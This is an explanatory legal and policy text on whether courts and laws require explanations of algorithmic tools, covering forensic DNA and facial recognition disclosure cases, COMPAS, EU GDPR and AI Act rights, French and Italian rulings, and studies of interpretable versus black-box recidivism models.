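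Wakefield also said he needed the code to exercise his constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him, but the court disagreed. New York Appellate Digest's *The DNA Evidence Generated by the TrueAllele Casework System Was Properly Admitted* (2022) notes that three concurring judges left open whether a defendant could get the code under a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and what they may do with it.

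These outcomes were typical. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reports that, by the company's own count, courts in 14 states had admitted TrueAllele's results and defence teams had failed 20 times to get its code.

### What reviewers found in the code

The courts in *Foley* and *Wakefield* may have missed problems like those reported in another DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). New York City's medical examiner had developed FST and used it in thousands of prosecutions. In June 2016 a federal judge took the unusual step of ordering the city to disclose the program's source code. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer working for the defence, examined the code and reported that it contained errors and did not carry out the method described in the validation studies.

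The city later stopped using FST. After that, in *People v. Thompson* (2019), a New York trial judge called the program a "black box", held that relying on it had been an error, and suggested reviewing convictions that rested on it (Garrett and Rudin, 2024, *The Right to a Glass Box*). In January 2022, a New Jersey appeals court reversed the convictions in *State of New Jersey v. Rochat* because prosecutors had not shown that FST was generally accepted.

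By then FST had influenced the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the most important ruling in favour of disclosure. Two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The officers chased and arrested Pickett and another man, and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Ordinary DNA analysis tied Pickett to the mask but produced no usable result from the swabs of the guns. TrueAllele identified him as a source of the DNA on the revolver.

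Prosecutors had never used TrueAllele in New Jersey, so they needed to show at a Frye hearing that it was reliable. Pickett asked for the source code and the records of its development. Cybergenetics offered to let his expert inspect the code under video surveillance, taking notes only with pen and paper and facing an automatic $1,000,000 fine for a breach. The company later dropped some conditions, but the two sides never agreed on terms.

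The appeal court ordered disclosure under a protective order. Its main reason was that the prosecution's studies could show that the statistical method worked, but not that the program carried it out correctly, which nobody outside the company had checked. A group advising the court pointed out that the version used on Pickett's samples was newer than every study. The court also cited a 2008 New Jersey case in which outside reviewers had found errors in a breathalyser's code, as well as coding errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele. STRmix (2021) replied that some of what the advisory briefs had said about its software was wrong.

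Under *Pickett*, once the prosecution shows good reason to keep material confidential, the defendant must show a "particularized need" for it. The judge considers whether expert evidence supports the request, how specific the request is, how a court could protect the company's property, and anything else particular to the case. EFF, a digital rights group, reports that a second court ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code in the same year.

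Perlin used TrueAllele's complexity as an argument against disclosing its code. The program has about 170,000 lines, and he estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read them all. But a reviewer can find a fault without reading or understanding all the code. Adams found the problem in FST by comparing what the code did with what its developers said it did.

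He could do this because people had written the code to carry out a design they had described. Reviewing a neural network's code would reveal much less, since its output depends mostly on learned weights that no one can read. A *Pickett* order is therefore much more useful against ordinary software, however long, than against the kind of AI people usually call a black box.

Testing can still persuade a New Jersey court after *Pickett*. In March 2025, the Superior Court judge in *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro* (2025) refused to exclude STRmix evidence against a man charged with murdering four relatives. The judge found in a 212-page ruling that STRmix had withstood repeated testing, according to NBC News' *N.J. judge allows use of powerful DNA tool in quadruple murder trial*.

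### Facial recognition

The same New Jersey appeal court extended *Pickett* to facial recognition in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). Detectives investigating a robbery had run an image through facial recognition software, which led them to Francisco Arteaga. His lawyers asked for thirteen items, including the software's name, source code and error rates, the facial measurements it used, the photograph the police submitted and any edits to it, the full list of possible matches, and the analyst's training. An expert explained why the defence needed them, and the court ordered the prosecution to hand over all thirteen.

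Other defendants started to ask for the same list, including Tybear Miles, whose case reached the state's highest court in 2026. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City, an informant who had not seen it identified a man in nearby video footage by a nickname and an Instagram account. Police ran the account's profile picture through facial recognition and got Miles's name, among others. Four people later identified him from footage taken at other times, or knew him by the nickname, but nobody said he was the shooter. Prosecutors produced four pages of search results, and one search listed Miles eighth out of ten. The state police had no record of any request, so it was unclear who had run the searches.

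In *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously held that prosecutors must disclose the name and version of the facial recognition software, its known error rates, the database, the operator and how the police used it, even though they did not plan to mention the technology at trial. Miles could use the information to question the identifications, criticise the investigation, or suggest that one of the other matches was the killer. The court said that this basic information will usually be the minimum for a fair trial. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken matches.

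But the court refused to turn the thirteen items into a checklist, and it reversed the order to disclose the source code. Miles can ask for the code again if he shows a particularised need for it. His lawyer had told the justices that he did not know whether the code was relevant to him. The court's examples of what prosecutors must produce cover, at least in part, every item on Arteaga's list except the source code and the facial measurements, the two that concern how the algorithm works.

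That may be less of a loss than it sounds, because modern facial recognition mostly relies on neural networks, which may use nothing that a person would call a measurement. Simpler facts would help Miles most. An expert told the court that police may set a low threshold so that the software always returns a full list of candidates. A jury would learn more about a man in eighth place from that threshold than from the code. In both facial recognition cases, the immediate obstacle was secrecy, some of it about what the police had done. The algorithms' complexity would have become a problem only after disclosure.

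The complexity of AI software counted against the defence in *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case in which the defence wanted to show the jury a mobile-phone video that the software had sharpened. *AI Due Process and Scientific Evidence* (Garrett, 2025), a set of slides that covers the case, quotes the judge's worry about a "trial within a trial" over a process that other experts could not review. The judge excluded the video. A strict rule against opaque AI can therefore exclude a defendant's evidence too.

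### Leaving it to the judges

The US Supreme Court declined to hear both *Loomis* and *Wakefield*, so what courts demand still depends on the state. Deeks (2019), in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that building the law case by case is a good approach. She wants judges to demand an explanation whenever a case depends on an algorithm's output, and to work out over time what counts as an adequate one. She calls the result a "common law" of explainable AI.

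Deeks reasons that a judge reviewing a government agency's decision might want an account of how the developers built and tested the whole model, while a defendant at sentencing wants to know what drove a single score. It would be hard to write a general statute that anticipates these different needs. Demands from judges would also change behaviour outside court, because agencies that expect a lawsuit would insist on explainable tools, giving developers a reason to build them. Deeks accepts that explanations can cost money, expose trade secrets and perhaps reduce accuracy, but thinks judges can weigh those drawbacks in each case.

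New Jersey's courts set a test in *Pickett*, applied it to a new technology in *Arteaga*, and in *Miles* corrected the trial judges who were applying *Arteaga* mechanically. The resulting disclosure law specifies which documents prosecutors must hand over, but hardly addresses what would count as explaining an output.

The method is also slow, and the delay harms defendants. Arteaga spent nearly four years in jail before trial while he fought for information about the software. Most American defendants plead guilty, so they never test the evidence. Deeks expected sentencing judges to want explanations for their own benefit, partly because they must give reasons and dislike being reversed on appeal. *Loomis* weakened that incentive in Wisconsin, where a judge who gives enough other reasons can consult an unexplained score with little risk of reversal.

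### A presumption in favour of glass boxes

Garrett and Rudin want a presumption that any AI the government uses in criminal cases is a glass box, which lawyers, judges and jurors can fully understand. The government could still use a black box, but it would have to justify the exception with strong evidence. At present, a defendant usually has to show why he needs to inspect the software, which is difficult when he can't see what might be wrong with it.

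Garrett and Rudin base this presumption on the right to a fair trial, equal protection and the rules on expert evidence. Much of their argument depends on the claim that interpretable systems can perform at least as well as opaque ones. Judges have hesitated to order disclosure partly because they assume that opaque systems are more accurate. If Garrett and Rudin are right, the government has no good reason to prefer a black box, and even a modest constitutional interest on the defendant's side should prevail. If an opaque tool were much better at some task, the presumption would be harder to defend for that task, although the government would have the evidence it needs to rebut it.

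The proposal fits risk scores best. Wisconsin could replace COMPAS with a published points table like the PSA, and a defendant like Loomis could then argue about the weights. DNA software is harder. Few jurors will fully understand TrueAllele's 170,000 lines of statistical code, so it might fail the standard even if every line is disclosed to comply with *Pickett*. A court would then have to exclude it, accept evidence that justifies an exception, or require only that an expert on each side can understand it. The third option seems the most realistic for forensic evidence, since jurors already depend on experts to explain ordinary DNA tests.

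### Does a black box give notice?

Garrett has since made a more direct constitutional argument in an article on procedural due process. Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "a black box system offers no notice". He argues that the person has nothing to respond to if nobody discloses which factors a system relied on or how much they counted.

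"No notice" overstates what happened in *Loomis*. Loomis knew that the judge had a COMPAS score, knew what it was, and could read 21 of the answers behind it. He had notice if that means being told what evidence the court has. Garrett must also argue that notice includes the factors and their weights. The obvious objection is that judges don't supply these either. The trial judge in *Loomis* named the crime, the record and the score, but never said how much each one mattered.

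Loomis could argue with the judge's reasons because he understood them. He could say that the crime was less serious than it looked, or that his record was old, but he could not challenge the score in this way. If COMPAS did treat being male as a risk factor, he might have had a strong argument that a court should discount that part of his score, but he could not make it without knowing whether that part existed. *Gardner* concerned information that a defendant had no chance "to deny or explain", and although Loomis could deny the answers on the form, he could not explain the score.

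How much the formula's secrecy should matter depends on how the score affected the sentence. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court told judges to decide how much process is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error, the likely value of an extra safeguard, and the burden on the government. Loomis had a serious interest in avoiding six years of confinement, and publishing the formula would burden the government little, at least in a state that can choose another supplier. But the Wisconsin court believed that the score had made little or no difference to the sentence. If so, publication would have done little for Loomis. The court relied, however, on the trial judge's own statement, made after Loomis had challenged the sentence. At sentencing, the judge had named the score as one of his reasons for refusing probation.

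The notice argument is persuasive where a score decides the outcome, as it could for the Houston teachers, and weaker where the score really is one factor among many. It is also mainly an argument against secrecy, since publishing the COMPAS formula would probably have given Loomis all the notice he asked for. A government using a neural network would also have to give the defendant an explanation of the output that he could understand and had reason to believe.

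## What right to an explanation do European and other laws give?

In the European Union, two laws give people a right to an explanation of an automated decision, so they don't have to argue from due process. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, covers decisions that software makes alone. The AI Act of 2024 covers decisions that people make with the help of certain "high-risk" AI systems, and also regulates how companies design those systems. Neither law is mainly about courts, and the leading cases concern a bank loan and a mobile phone contract.

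### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. When an organisation makes such a decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

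Shortly before the EU adopted the AI Act, the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc noted that lawyers had long disagreed about whether that phrase creates a right to an explanation. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, part of its preamble, which can guide judges but is not binding by itself. The word "solely" was another weakness, because an organisation could apparently avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software produced.

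The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what EU law means, dealt with the second problem first, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after getting the applicant's score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA would not reveal which facts it had used or how it weighed them. It argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

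The court disagreed. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which lenders rely heavily. The agency therefore owes the explanation. Otherwise that duty would fall on the bank, which could not explain the score, rather than on the agency, which could. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

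An employee's signature is therefore not enough to take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. But outsiders will find it hard to prove that the employee relied heavily on the score. If a European official said, as the trial judge did in *Loomis*, that the score had made no difference to a welfare decision, Article 22 might not apply.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what the explanation must contain. A phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight, and sent her a score that showed very good credit. The Vienna court hearing her case suspected that this information was wrong, since the agency's actual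 assessment had led to the refusal.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used. The court reasoned that people have a right to contest automated decisions and can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons for them. The words "actually applied" seem to require an explanation that is faithful to what the agency did, not just plausible.

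The agency does not have to disclose its full algorithm, and doing so would not be enough, because the court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. But an organisation cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse for explaining nothing. The court added that in a case like this one, a national judge could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

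An organisation can produce a counterfactual without understanding its model, by changing an input and running the software again, so the ruling is compatible with black boxes. It could also leave people knowing little. The 21-year-old with a PSA score of 4 might learn that he would have scored 3 at the age of 23, but not that his pending charge accounted for half his points. The court said only that a counterfactual could be enough, so a national judge may ask for more.

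The ruling is stricter about trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would expose a business secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must hand the material to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The Wisconsin court did not require this in *Loomis*.

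It is less clear how the woman could check whether the explanation was true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted her to receive the formula, the value the agency had assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores the same rule had produced over a year. She could then have checked the agency's account against other cases. The CJEU did not require all this, but held that she could see her actual credit profile and have any difference from the earlier score explained. The agency had apparently misled her once already, and she would still have to trust its description of its method unless a judge or regulator checked it.

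### Decisions that people make with AI

The GDPR right has two large gaps for legal AI. It covers only fully automated decisions, and judges normally make the final decision themselves. The GDPR also doesn't apply when police, prosecutors and criminal courts process data to deal with crime. A separate law, Directive 2016/680, covers that work, and its right of access doesn't include information about the logic behind a decision. A European defendant with a risk score therefore could not simply rely on the Austrian phone case.

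Article 86 of the AI Act addresses both gaps. The table compares the GDPR right with the article's current text, as published in *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the explanation | The organisation that controls the data, including an agency whose scores others rely on heavily | The deployer, meaning whoever uses the AI system under its own authority |
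| Which decisions | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Those based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision |
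| Main limits | A court or regulator may withhold trade secrets and other people's data | EU or national law may make exceptions, and the right applies only where EU law does not already provide it |

AlgoSoc asked what the AI Act's new right would add if the GDPR already contained one. For courts it adds a lot, because it covers decisions that human judges make and can apply in criminal cases. But it requires more explanation of the decision than of the software. A judge might satisfy it by writing that a risk score was one of three considerations and naming the other two, without explaining why the defendant scored 4. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, says the GDPR's definition of the right carries over to the AI Act, which would make that answer inadequate. BEUC wants the EU to issue guidelines on what a meaningful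 explanation is.

A defendant may also have to argue that Article 86 applies. The preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* prints beside the article, refers to decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, but that word is not in the article itself. A judge who gave the score little weight could cite the preamble and refuse to explain. The article also covers only decisions that the deployer takes. If a probation service runs a risk tool and a judge reads its report, the service is the deployer but the judge makes the decision. SCHUFA closed a similar gap in the GDPR, and the court might well do the same here.

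### Which court tools are high-risk

Article 86 applies only to uses listed in Annex III. Under justice, the annex lists systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. It also covers similar tools for arbitrators if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Systems that police or prosecutors use to assess the risk of reoffending or the reliability of evidence are listed separately, under law enforcement.

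The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence regulators, according to Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *AI Act Update*. The draft classifies software that drafts judgments as high-risk, even for small claims, along with software that reads the facts of a case and suggests relevant precedents. Search engines that find cases by keyword or area of law are not high-risk, nor is software that transcribes hearings, anonymises judgments or assigns cases to judges by workload.

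Human review does not change the classification, so the Rotterdam drafting pilot would probably be high-risk no matter how thoroughly the judges rewrote the drafts. A system on the high-risk list can still be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or if it improves work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the style of a judgment. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption, so a typical risk score would not.

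Some of these distinctions are hard to defend. The European Commission would leave out a program that builds a timeline of events from the evidence, reasoning that it organises the material without evaluating it. But building a timeline requires deciding which events belong in it, and a judge who reads the timeline instead of the documents may miss whatever the program omitted.

The justice heading also excludes tools intended for the parties and their lawyers. A law firm can predict a ruling or draft a pleading with a model that no one understands, and this part of the Act gives the other side no right to an explanation.

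Very simple tools may fall outside the Act. In a footnote about websites that advise people how to vote, the European Commission explains that a static questionnaire with fixed scoring would not count as an AI system. By the same reasoning, a points table like the PSA might not count either. Exempting a published table would do little harm, but secret tables would be exempt too. If COMPAS is as simple as Rudin suspects, its owner could argue that it is not an AI system.

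### What providers must build

The AI Act also imposes duties on providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions with information about the system, including its accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override it.

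These duties mainly help the judge or official who uses the system. A defendant benefits only indirectly, if a better-informed judge notices that a score is unreliable.

None of these provisions in either law requires a specific technique or bans black boxes outright. A provider could build a points table or attach feature attributions to a neural network, although whether such attributions can satisfy the law is partly a technical question. The AI Act bans some systems, including those that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. That ban depends on what information the prediction uses, so a tool could violate it even if people can read how it works.

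### Most of the AI Act's duties have not started

The EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems shortly before they were due to take effect because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the rules for Annex III systems, including Articles 13 and 14, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

Apart from its outright bans, the Act will not apply to systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows. Once a vendor has sold one copy before the deadline, the exemption covers later copies of the same design. A private arbitration service could therefore keep using an old, opaque system indefinitely. Tech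 Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* criticises this as a structural gap in the law. A language model that its vendor keeps replacing would probably lose the exemption sooner than one that never changes.

The amendments did not postpone Article 86, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Every system in use today will also count as an older system in December 2027. Someone who asked a court for an Article 86 explanation in late 2026 would have a weak case, although the GDPR right already applies in full.

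### From the main factors to the whole model

Bibal and colleagues, who wrote before both CJEU rulings, sorted legal requirements for explanation into four levels, from least to most strict. The first requires only the main features behind a decision, the second requires all the features, the third requires an account of how the features combined, and the fourth requires the whole model.

The PSA shows how much these levels differ. At the lowest level, the 21-year-old would learn that his pending charge and his age counted most. At the second, he would get the list of seven facts, and at the third, he would see that he got three, two and one points, for a total of six. He would receive the points table only at the highest level, and it would also let him work out anyone else's score.

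Article 86, which covers the "main elements of the decision", is near the bottom of this scale. The Austrian phone case requires more. The agency must identify the data it used and the principles it applied, but a judge may accept a counterfactual instead of an account of how the features combined. Neither requires anyone to disclose the whole model.

Public bodies must also state the grounds for their decisions, whether or not they use software. Bibal and colleagues find this duty in administrative law as well as in the courts. It requires a court to justify its decision, but it can also force the court to explain its software. If a judge cites a risk score as a ground for detention and the defence argues that the score is wrong, the judge has to respond, and she can hardly do that without knowing something about how the tool produced the score. This duty already binds judges, regardless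 of the AI Act's timetable or the court's own rules on using AI.

### Stricter rulings in France and Italy

National courts have sometimes required more of public bodies than EU law does. In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council upheld a law that let agencies make some individual decisions by algorithm alone, but it set strict conditions. The agency must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it handled their case. The agency may not base a decision on the algorithm alone if disclosing how the algorithm works would reveal a protected secret, or if the algorithm can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

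That is close to a ban on black boxes, though only for decisions that no human makes. The condition about revising rules would still allow a neural network that the agency trained, approved and then left unchanged. The duty to explain each case in detail is the bigger obstacle, because an agency would struggle to explain decisions if it could not understand how the network reached them. An agency can avoid all of these conditions by having an official actually make the decision.

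French data protection law also forbids judges to base a decision that assesses someone's behaviour on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The ban applies whether or not people can understand how the tool works, so it could exclude a COMPAS score as a ground for a sentence even if the company published the formula.

The Italian Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, required more disclosure in 2019. Software had assigned schoolteachers to posts around the country, and some were sent far from home without knowing why. The Council ruled in April that the teachers could not understand how the software had allocated the posts, and that the procedure was defective for that reason alone. It also held that people must be able to know who wrote an algorithm, how they developed it, which data it uses and what priorities it follows. The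 agency must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens can read it and judges can review it.

In December 2019 the Council added that a company supplying software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency this use requires, and cannot rely on commercial confidentiality. The CJEU's later ruling on trade secrets is less strict because it lets a court weigh the company's interests against the individual's. The judge in the Houston teachers' case left the trade secret protected.

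The Italian rulings are at or near the top of Bibal and colleagues' scale. They suit software that follows human-written rules, like the program that assigned the teachers. It is hard to see how an agency could translate a neural network into a legal rule, because the network may not follow one. An Italian agency that wanted to use a neural network would have to persuade a court that a looser description was enough.

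### The United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of an automated decision, but it has rules for particular kinds of decision, the most developed of which concern credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific main reasons. This requirement is at the lowest level of the scale. The official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it lets a lender name a factor, such as length of residence, without saying how or why it counted against the applicant.

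The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees this law, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 about lenders that use complex algorithms. In its view, a lender may not use a model so opaque that the lender cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal, and may not simply pick the nearest reason from a standard form. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025. The statute still requires specific reasons, so a rejected applicant can make the same argument, but without the agency's published support. In the EU, the CJEU's ruling that complexity does not excuse a failure to explain a decision is binding.

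Colorado has come closer to a general right. In 2024 it passed a statute on AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, but the legislature delayed it and then re-enacted it in a new form, which is due to start on 1 January 2027. The 2024 version would have entitled anyone who received an unfavourable decision to the principal reasons, including how and how much the system contributed, and to a chance to correct wrong data and appeal. It listed decisions about jobs, education, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services, but not bail or sentencing, so it would have been little use to a defendant like Loomis.

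## Does a model people can read predict less accurately?

A court or agency that has to explain its software could buy software that people can read. Many people assume that such software would predict less accurately, because a complicated model can pick up patterns that a short formula misses. If they are right, using a readable risk score would lead courts to jail more harmless people and release more dangerous ones, and a judge might reasonably prefer a black box. Garrett and Rudin's proposed presumption in favour of readable models, or "glass boxes", depends largely on this assumption being wrong.

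Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, but she argues only that it is not inevitable, and that it is usually small or absent for structured data with meaningful variables, such as a table with columns for age and number of convictions. She concludes that high-stakes decisions should use readable models, partly because she also distrusts explanations added to opaque ones. She criticises a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart was not plotted from data, and its axes have no units.

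Rudin also thinks that readability can improve accuracy. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came when her team could read the results, notice errors in the data and wrong assumptions about how it arose, and fix them. A test on a fixed dataset doesn't measure this benefit. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition and told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well, and one she had helped build won a prize.

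### A risk model in four lines

The best-known example from criminal justice comes from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. They used records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores before trial, and tried to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. Their software looks for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

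error rate + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. They set λ at 0.005, so an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point. With 6,217 people in each training set, that means correcting about 31 predictions. The software works out the best result that any list with a given beginning could achieve, and discards all of them at once if it has already found something better. It can therefore prove that no other list it could have built from the same conditions does better on the training data. This is one of the lists it produced:

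1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The list predicts no new charge for the 21-year-old who scored 4 on the PSA, because he is too old for the first rule and his one earlier conviction is too few for the second and third. If the court also counted his pending charge as a prior offence, he would have two, and the second rule would predict a new charge. If he were 20, the first rule would predict one even if he had a clean record. His lawyer could argue about what counts as a prior offence. The lawyer could also argue about whether a court should hold his sex against him, which Loomis could not do with COMPAS.

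To measure accuracy, Angelino and colleagues divided the records into ten parts, built a list from nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The ten lists were close variants of the one above and got 66.5% of the test cases right on average. COMPAS got 66.0% right if a score of 5 or more out of 10 counts as predicting a new charge. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, did not do significantly better, and neither did several other machine-learning methods.

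Like COMPAS, the short lists wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones, even though none of the lists used race when the software was allowed to. Angelino and colleagues suggest this is because black defendants in these records were younger on average and had more past crimes (4.4, against 2.6 for white defendants). Anyone can check this explanation against the rules.

The tie shows that COMPAS's secret formula and more than 130 inputs gave Broward County no extra accuracy on this measure. It is weak evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy, because COMPAS itself may be fairly simple. The comparison with random forests is better evidence.

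### Six kinds of rearrest

A larger test gives a more mixed result. In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015), Zeng, Ustun and Rudin used records of 33,796 prisoners released in 15 US states in 1994. They compared how well nine methods predicted six kinds of arrest over the next three years from the same 48 yes-or-no facts about each prisoner. One method produced points tables with at most eight items.

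The table below gives each method's AUC on prisoners whose records were not used to train it. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who was rearrested above a randomly chosen person who was not. Guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

| Arrest for | Points table | Random forest | Best of the nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crime | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Drug offence | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
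| General violence | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Domestic violence | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Sexual violence | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Fatal violence | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

For five of the six outcomes, the points table came within 0.02 of the best method. It did much worse on fatal violence, for which police arrested only 0.7% of the prisoners. Boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, did best on that outcome. Complexity alone did not help, since the random forest did no better than guessing.

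Standard methods for building decision trees, which people think of as readable, also did little or no better than guessing on the three rarest outcomes. An agency that concludes readable models are inaccurate because a neural network beat its off-the-shelf tree may have used a poor method for building the tree. Rudin complains about comparisons of this kind, which set a tree algorithm from 1984 against deep learning from 2018.

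The points table for any crime gives a prisoner 2 points for being 18 to 24 at release, 2 for five or more earlier arrests and 1 for an earlier misdemeanour arrest. It subtracts 1 for being 40 or older and 1 for having no earlier arrests. The table predicts an arrest if the total is above 1. It flagged 76.6% of the people who were rearrested, but also 44.5% of those who were not. Zeng and colleagues suggest it for screening and say that sentencing needs a model with few false alarms, so a judge could learn the table in a minute and still have good reason not to jail anyone because of it.

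Rudin worked on both of these studies, which promote methods she helped develop, but other researchers have mostly found similar results. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review from 2022, found that random forests and logistic regression performed similarly at predicting reoffending. Logistic regression adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability, so a person can read it if the list of facts is short.

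### Two facts, or twenty strangers

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, simplified the model even further. They found that a formula with only two inputs, age and number of past convictions, was nearly equivalent to COMPAS with its 137. With seven inputs, a logistic regression was right 66.6% of the time, against 65.4% for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

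They also compared COMPAS with people recruited online. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real Broward County defendants, giving their age, sex, charge and record, and predicted who would reoffend within two years. Twenty people judged each of 1,000 defendants. Individuals were right about 62% of the time on average, but the majority vote of each group of twenty was right for 67% of defendants. COMPAS was right for 65.2% of the same defendants, which was not significantly different from the majority vote.

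Specialists in risk assessment objected strongly to Dressel and Farid's study. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out that COMPAS beat the individual participants by a small but statistically significant margin. They also argue that the experiment made the task too easy, because the descriptions contained almost nothing except good predictors and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. A judge has to sift through a thick file and rarely learns whether a prediction was correct.

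Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 participants. When they copied the original conditions, they got much the same accuracy, with 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for their own logistic regression. People did worse than the algorithms on three other sets of cases. On violent reoffending in Broward County, for example, COMPAS and the regression both reached 89%, while participants got 83% with feedback and 60% without it. However, only 11% of those defendants reoffended violently, so predicting that none of them would is also about 89% accurate.

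This is good evidence for using a statistical tool instead of unaided judgement, but not for using a black box. Lin and colleagues' own model was a logistic regression, and it did at least as well as the commercial tools in the comparisons they report. A court that accepted all their findings could still choose a formula it can publish.

### Why many models tie

These ties occur because both kinds of model are limited by the same data. Suppose a dataset contains 100 men aged 22 with two prior offences, of whom 55 were rearrested and 45 were not. A model given only their age, sex and record has to make the same prediction for all of them, so it gets at least 45 wrong, even if it is a neural network. The two groups may differ because of a new job, a bad friend or luck, none of which is in the data.

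Two models can also make different predictions for many people in groups like this and still be about equally accurate. A model that predicts rearrest for all 100 men gets only ten more right than a model that predicts the opposite. If the second model gets ten more right in another group, the two are equally accurate overall, even though they make opposite predictions for all 100 men. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many different but similarly accurate models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

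Rudin uses the effect to explain why accurate, readable models should be common. She defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose accuracy is within a chosen distance of the best. If the set is large and its members differ a lot, it probably contains at least one simple model. She presents this as a theory, and a large set could still contain no simple model, or only one that nobody can find in a reasonable time. But the theory does explain why such different methods got almost the same results on recidivism.

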